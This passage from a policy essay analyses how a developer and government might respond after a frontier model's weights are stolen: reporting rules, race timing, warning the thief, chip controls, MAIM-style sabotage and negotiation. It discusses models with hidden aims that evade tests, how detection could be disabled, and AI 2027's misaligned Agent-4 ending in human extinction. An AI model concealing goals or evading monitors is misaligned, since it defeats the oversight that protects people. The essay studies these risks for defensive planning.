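New York's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later one. These are small sums for companies that earn billions, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more. US securities rules also require listed companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The US attorney general can delay that disclosure on national security grounds.

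California and New York keep incident reports out of public records and plan to publish only anonymised yearly summaries. This secrecy helps after a theft because a public announcement could frighten other developers into hurrying. But a rival with the same security weakness might not hear about it in time. A developer could solve this by privately telling the other leading companies how the thieves got in, without saying what they took.

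### Slow down, carry on or speed up

Once a developer knows who has the model, it can decide whether to change its own pace. X needs 8 months to finish at full speed, and would like to add 12 months of safety work. Here is what that does to the race if Y has the stolen weights and takes no precautions at all:

| Y's compute compared with X's | Y finishes after | X finishes after, with the safety work | Result |
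|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 40 months | 20 months | X is 20 months ahead |
| Two-fifths | 20 months | 20 months | A tie |
| Half | 16 months | 20 months | Y is 4 months ahead |
| The same | 8 months | 20 months | Y is 12 months ahead |

X therefore has time for the 12 months of safety work if Y has less than two-fifths of X's compute. In general, X can spend as long on safety work as the lead it still has after the theft. If the thief has a fifth of X's compute, X could do all the safety work it had planned and still finish well ahead. A government that responded to such a theft by demanding maximum speed would be giving up safety unnecessarily, because X would already have a sufficient lead.

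X can't be sure of the figures, but the conclusion holds up fairly well. If progress were twice as fast for both sides, X would finish after 16 months, including the safety work, and Y after 20. If it were four times as fast, X would finish after 14 months and Y after 10. X could plan for this by doing the safety work in stages and checking the speed of its own research after each one, since that is its best evidence of Y's speed.

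If X and Y have equal compute, X has no spare time for safety work. X could skip that work and perhaps tie, or do it and lose. Only an agreement with Y, or something that slows Y down, would give X more time.

Speeding up could still be the right decision if X's victory would make Y's copy less dangerous, for instance because X's better models could defend against it. In the earlier risk formula, a careful holder with a 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe and a reckless thief with a 30 per cent risk create a total risk of 37 per cent. If the holder hurries and doubles its own risk to 20 per cent, it has to cut the thief's risk to about 21 per cent just to break even, and it would have to do this before the thief's model caused an accident.

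Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about speeding up. If people start using AI to build better AI as fast as they can, they write, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They expect officials to take the risk anyway. In the Cold War some people thought that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war, and similar reasoning could lead a government to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of its AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

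A theft would encourage this reasoning because it makes the rival's threat vivid while the danger from the model itself stays abstract. The government might tighten the developer's security after the theft and then push it to move faster, as in the steal-then-secure scenario from the forum debate.

### Telling the thief what is wrong with the model

A developer that knows its stolen model has a serious fault may want to tell the thief. Suppose the developer has found a hidden aim that the thief's own tests would miss 60 per cent of the time. If the thief believed a warning and stopped using the model half the time, the chance that it would use the faulty model would fall from 60 to 30 per cent. Few other responses could reduce the risk as much with so little effort.

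The thief would have good reason to doubt the warning, because the developer wants the thief to stop using the model and would call it dangerous whether or not it was. The warning would be more convincing if it came with a test the thief could run on its own copy. The developer could provide prompts that make the model misbehave, or describe where in the model researchers found the hidden aim. A government that thought an American company was bluffing could then check within days.

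Useful evidence can also be dangerous to share. Prompts that make the stolen model misbehave might work on the developer's own service, which runs the same model or a closely related one. An explanation of how the developer detects bad behaviour might help the thief turn the detection off. The developer would have to repair its own version first and withhold anything that would mainly help with misuse. A private company would also need permission from its government, because export laws restrict what it can send to a foreign rival.

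Sharing safety methods with the thief, rather than only a warning about one fault, could lead it into what Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley", where a model is just safe enough to tempt someone to deploy it. The reckless thief in the earlier example has a 50 per cent chance of deploying the model and a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 30 per cent. If the shared methods halved the chance of catastrophe after deployment but made the thief certain to deploy, the overall risk would still be 30 per cent. Sharing helps most when the thief was going to deploy the model anyway.

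States have helped those who stole from them or their allies before. Pakistan built its uranium enrichment programme with centrifuge designs that the scientist A. Q. Khan took from a European company. After 2001 the United States secretly spent close to $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons and materials. American officials had decided that they could not take the weapons away and would be safer if nobody else got them. The comparison is imperfect, because Pakistan's weapons did what their owners wanted. Anyone warning a thief about a misaligned model would have to persuade it that the model itself was the problem.

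### Courts and chips

Prosecution works best against insiders within the developer's own country. American prosecutors could bring Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, to trial because he was living in the United States. They charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. X would have needed less than half that time to finish its work, so a prosecution like his can't preserve a lead. It is useful for discouraging other employees from theft, and perhaps for stopping an insider from selling further copies.

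Criminal prosecution is much less effective when the thieves work for a foreign state. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. Such charges can still publicly identify the state responsible and give allies a reason to cooperate. But developers may be slow to call the police because a trial could reveal how they protect their systems.

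Chip restrictions do more to extend the lead, because they act on the advantage in compute, which a theft doesn't change. If Y has half of X's compute, X has a lead of 8 months after the theft. If sanctions cut Y's compute to a third of X's, the lead doubles to 16 months. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments track where advanced chips are, watch for suspicious shipments and build location features into the chips to make smuggling harder.

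The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has fewer new measures left to use against a thief there than against one that can still buy chips freely. New restrictions also don't remove the chips a thief already has, and they could make the thief less careful. Safety tests need computing power, and a laboratory that is short of chips and under pressure to catch up may use what it has for research instead.

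Sanctions could also discourage others from handling the stolen model. A government could penalise cloud companies that host it and firms that buy services built on it. This would be useful against a company or criminal group that wanted customers, but of little use against a state that kept the model to itself.

### Sabotage

Sabotage is the most direct way to slow a thief down. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will not let a rival build a dominant AI unopposed, because they would be in danger whether or not the rival kept control of it. A state that tries should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

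They list the possible attacks in order of escalation, starting with spying on a developer's messages and devices. Next comes covert sabotage, such as degrading a rival's training runs or making its chips fail more often. Then come open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, since hackers can do a lot of damage and training runs are unpredictable enough to hide it.

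Hendrycks and colleagues put weight theft on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert sabotage. By that measure, a victim that secretly sabotaged the thief's next training run would be responding at the same level. The thief might still see this as an escalation, since it only copied a file and the victim destroyed something. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the rungs in advance so that neither side misreads an attack.

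The paper's main concern is a state that races ahead, and after a theft that could be the state whose weights were stolen. If it sped up to restore its lead, it would give the thief a reason to attack its data centres, so it would have some reason for restraint even if it cared only about winning.

If Y has as much compute as X, sabotage is the only use of force that could give X more time. Stopping Y's research for six months would give X six months for safety work. If Y retaliated just as effectively, X would gain no lead, but both would finish six months later. Hendrycks and colleagues would count that as a partial success, since they hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. Whether the delay made the world safer would depend on safety researchers being able to keep working during it.

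Critics, including analysts at RAND, have questioned how far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A missile launch is visible and its meaning is clear, but there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, and research can continue undetected by satellites. The strategy's requirements also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, yet they value cyberattacks partly because these leave few signs, and an attack doesn't deter a state that thinks its training run failed by chance.

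Sabotage can delay the training of a successor model, which needs a very large data centre, much more easily than it can stop a thief from running the stolen model on a few thousand chips. If an attack deletes the stolen weights, the thief can restore them from a backup. Clumsy sabotage might also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, for example by disabling the thief's monitoring systems or corrupting a model that was already hard to control.

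The best-known precedent for sabotage is Stuxnet, which destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months and later expanded its programme. This fits the view that sabotage only delays a rival, which helps only a holder with a plan for using the extra time.

### A fictional theft, in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, connects several of these choices. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has the best models, and Chinese intelligence believes it can steal one, but perhaps only once. It considers taking a model called Agent-1 in 2026 but decides to wait for a better one.

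The scenario AI 2027 describes China stealing Agent-2, a model that has been speeding up research at the US company OpenBrain, in February 2027. One of OpenBrain's AI agents notices an unusual transfer of data, and the company tells the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, but China has already moved much of its computing into a heavily guarded zone cut off from the internet, and the attacks do little damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

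OpenBrain keeps building stronger models. In the autumn its researchers find evidence that the newest one, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to stop using it. DeepCent is only about two months behind. The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and people keep control, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

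The story is weak evidence because its authors chose what would happen, but it does show how the decisions affect each other. The government responds quickly on security and retaliation, where it has experienced staff and familiar procedures, but nobody uses the months after the theft to plan what the company would do if its next model turned out to be dangerous. The retaliation fails because the thief knew the theft was coming and had time to prepare its defences. A real government could check for such preparations before retaliating.

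In the fictional case, the theft does the most harm about eight months later, when it makes two months seem too little time to stop. An agreement between the two governments soon after the theft might have changed that.

### Negotiating with the thief

A theft gives the two sides unusual common ground, because each knows exactly what the stolen model can do. The original holder also knows about faults in it that the thief would like to understand. Neither side can prove that it has nothing better. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, two firms could both hold back if the danger was high enough and each could see the other's progress. Two states with the same model and similar computing power would be close to that case, except in how well each could see the other's progress.

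After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. Governments could use the channel to warn about a faulty stolen model within hours, without making a public accusation. The sender could address the warning to "anyone who might have this model", so that the thief could heed it without admitting anything.

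The channel creates no obligation to act on a message. The two governments had not agreed on a name for the dialogue. The Americans named it after superintelligence, while China's statement called it a dialogue on AI.

Negotiators would probably do better to bargain over how the thief uses the model than over its return, since nobody could verify that the thief had deleted every copy. The thief might agree to run it only in data centres open to inspectors, or to hold off training a successor as long as the original developer did the same. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually do some of the inspecting, though they call the idea speculative. An AI could examine a site's code and report only whether the site was building a prohibited kind of model, without revealing other secrets as a human inspector might. They have little faith in voluntary pauses, because without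 verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, but they think the threat of sabotage could persuade states to accept inspections.

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a time, but American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. The agreement also did not cover espionage for national security, and a state that stole a frontier model would almost certainly say it did so for that purpose.

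### Plans made in advance

Few public plans cover the period after a theft, especially compared with the amount of advice on preventing one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The definition of these incidents is narrow, so a developer could comply without saying what it would do about a theft that had not yet injured anyone.

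A former security professional gave the likely reason in an online discussion of RAND's SL5, a security level meant to withstand roughly a thousand experts who spend years and up to a billion dollars on one target. The commenter did not believe that any measures could protect a file in regular use from such an effort for two years, and so preferred to prepare for the aftermath. But the commenter expected companies to avoid this too, because they would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

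Existing exercises mostly deal with the wider AI race. *AI 2027* drew on wargames in which players took the roles of companies and governments. An exercise about theft alone could start with an ambiguous alarm and have players decide what to tell the government, whether to change the training schedule, and who would speak to the other side.

Some preparations have to be made before a theft. A watermark has to be in the model before anyone copies it, and investigators will need traffic records that someone decided to keep months earlier. During testing, when its staff know the model's faults best, a developer can also write a warning about them for a possible thief. It can agree with its government in advance on who is allowed to send the warning.
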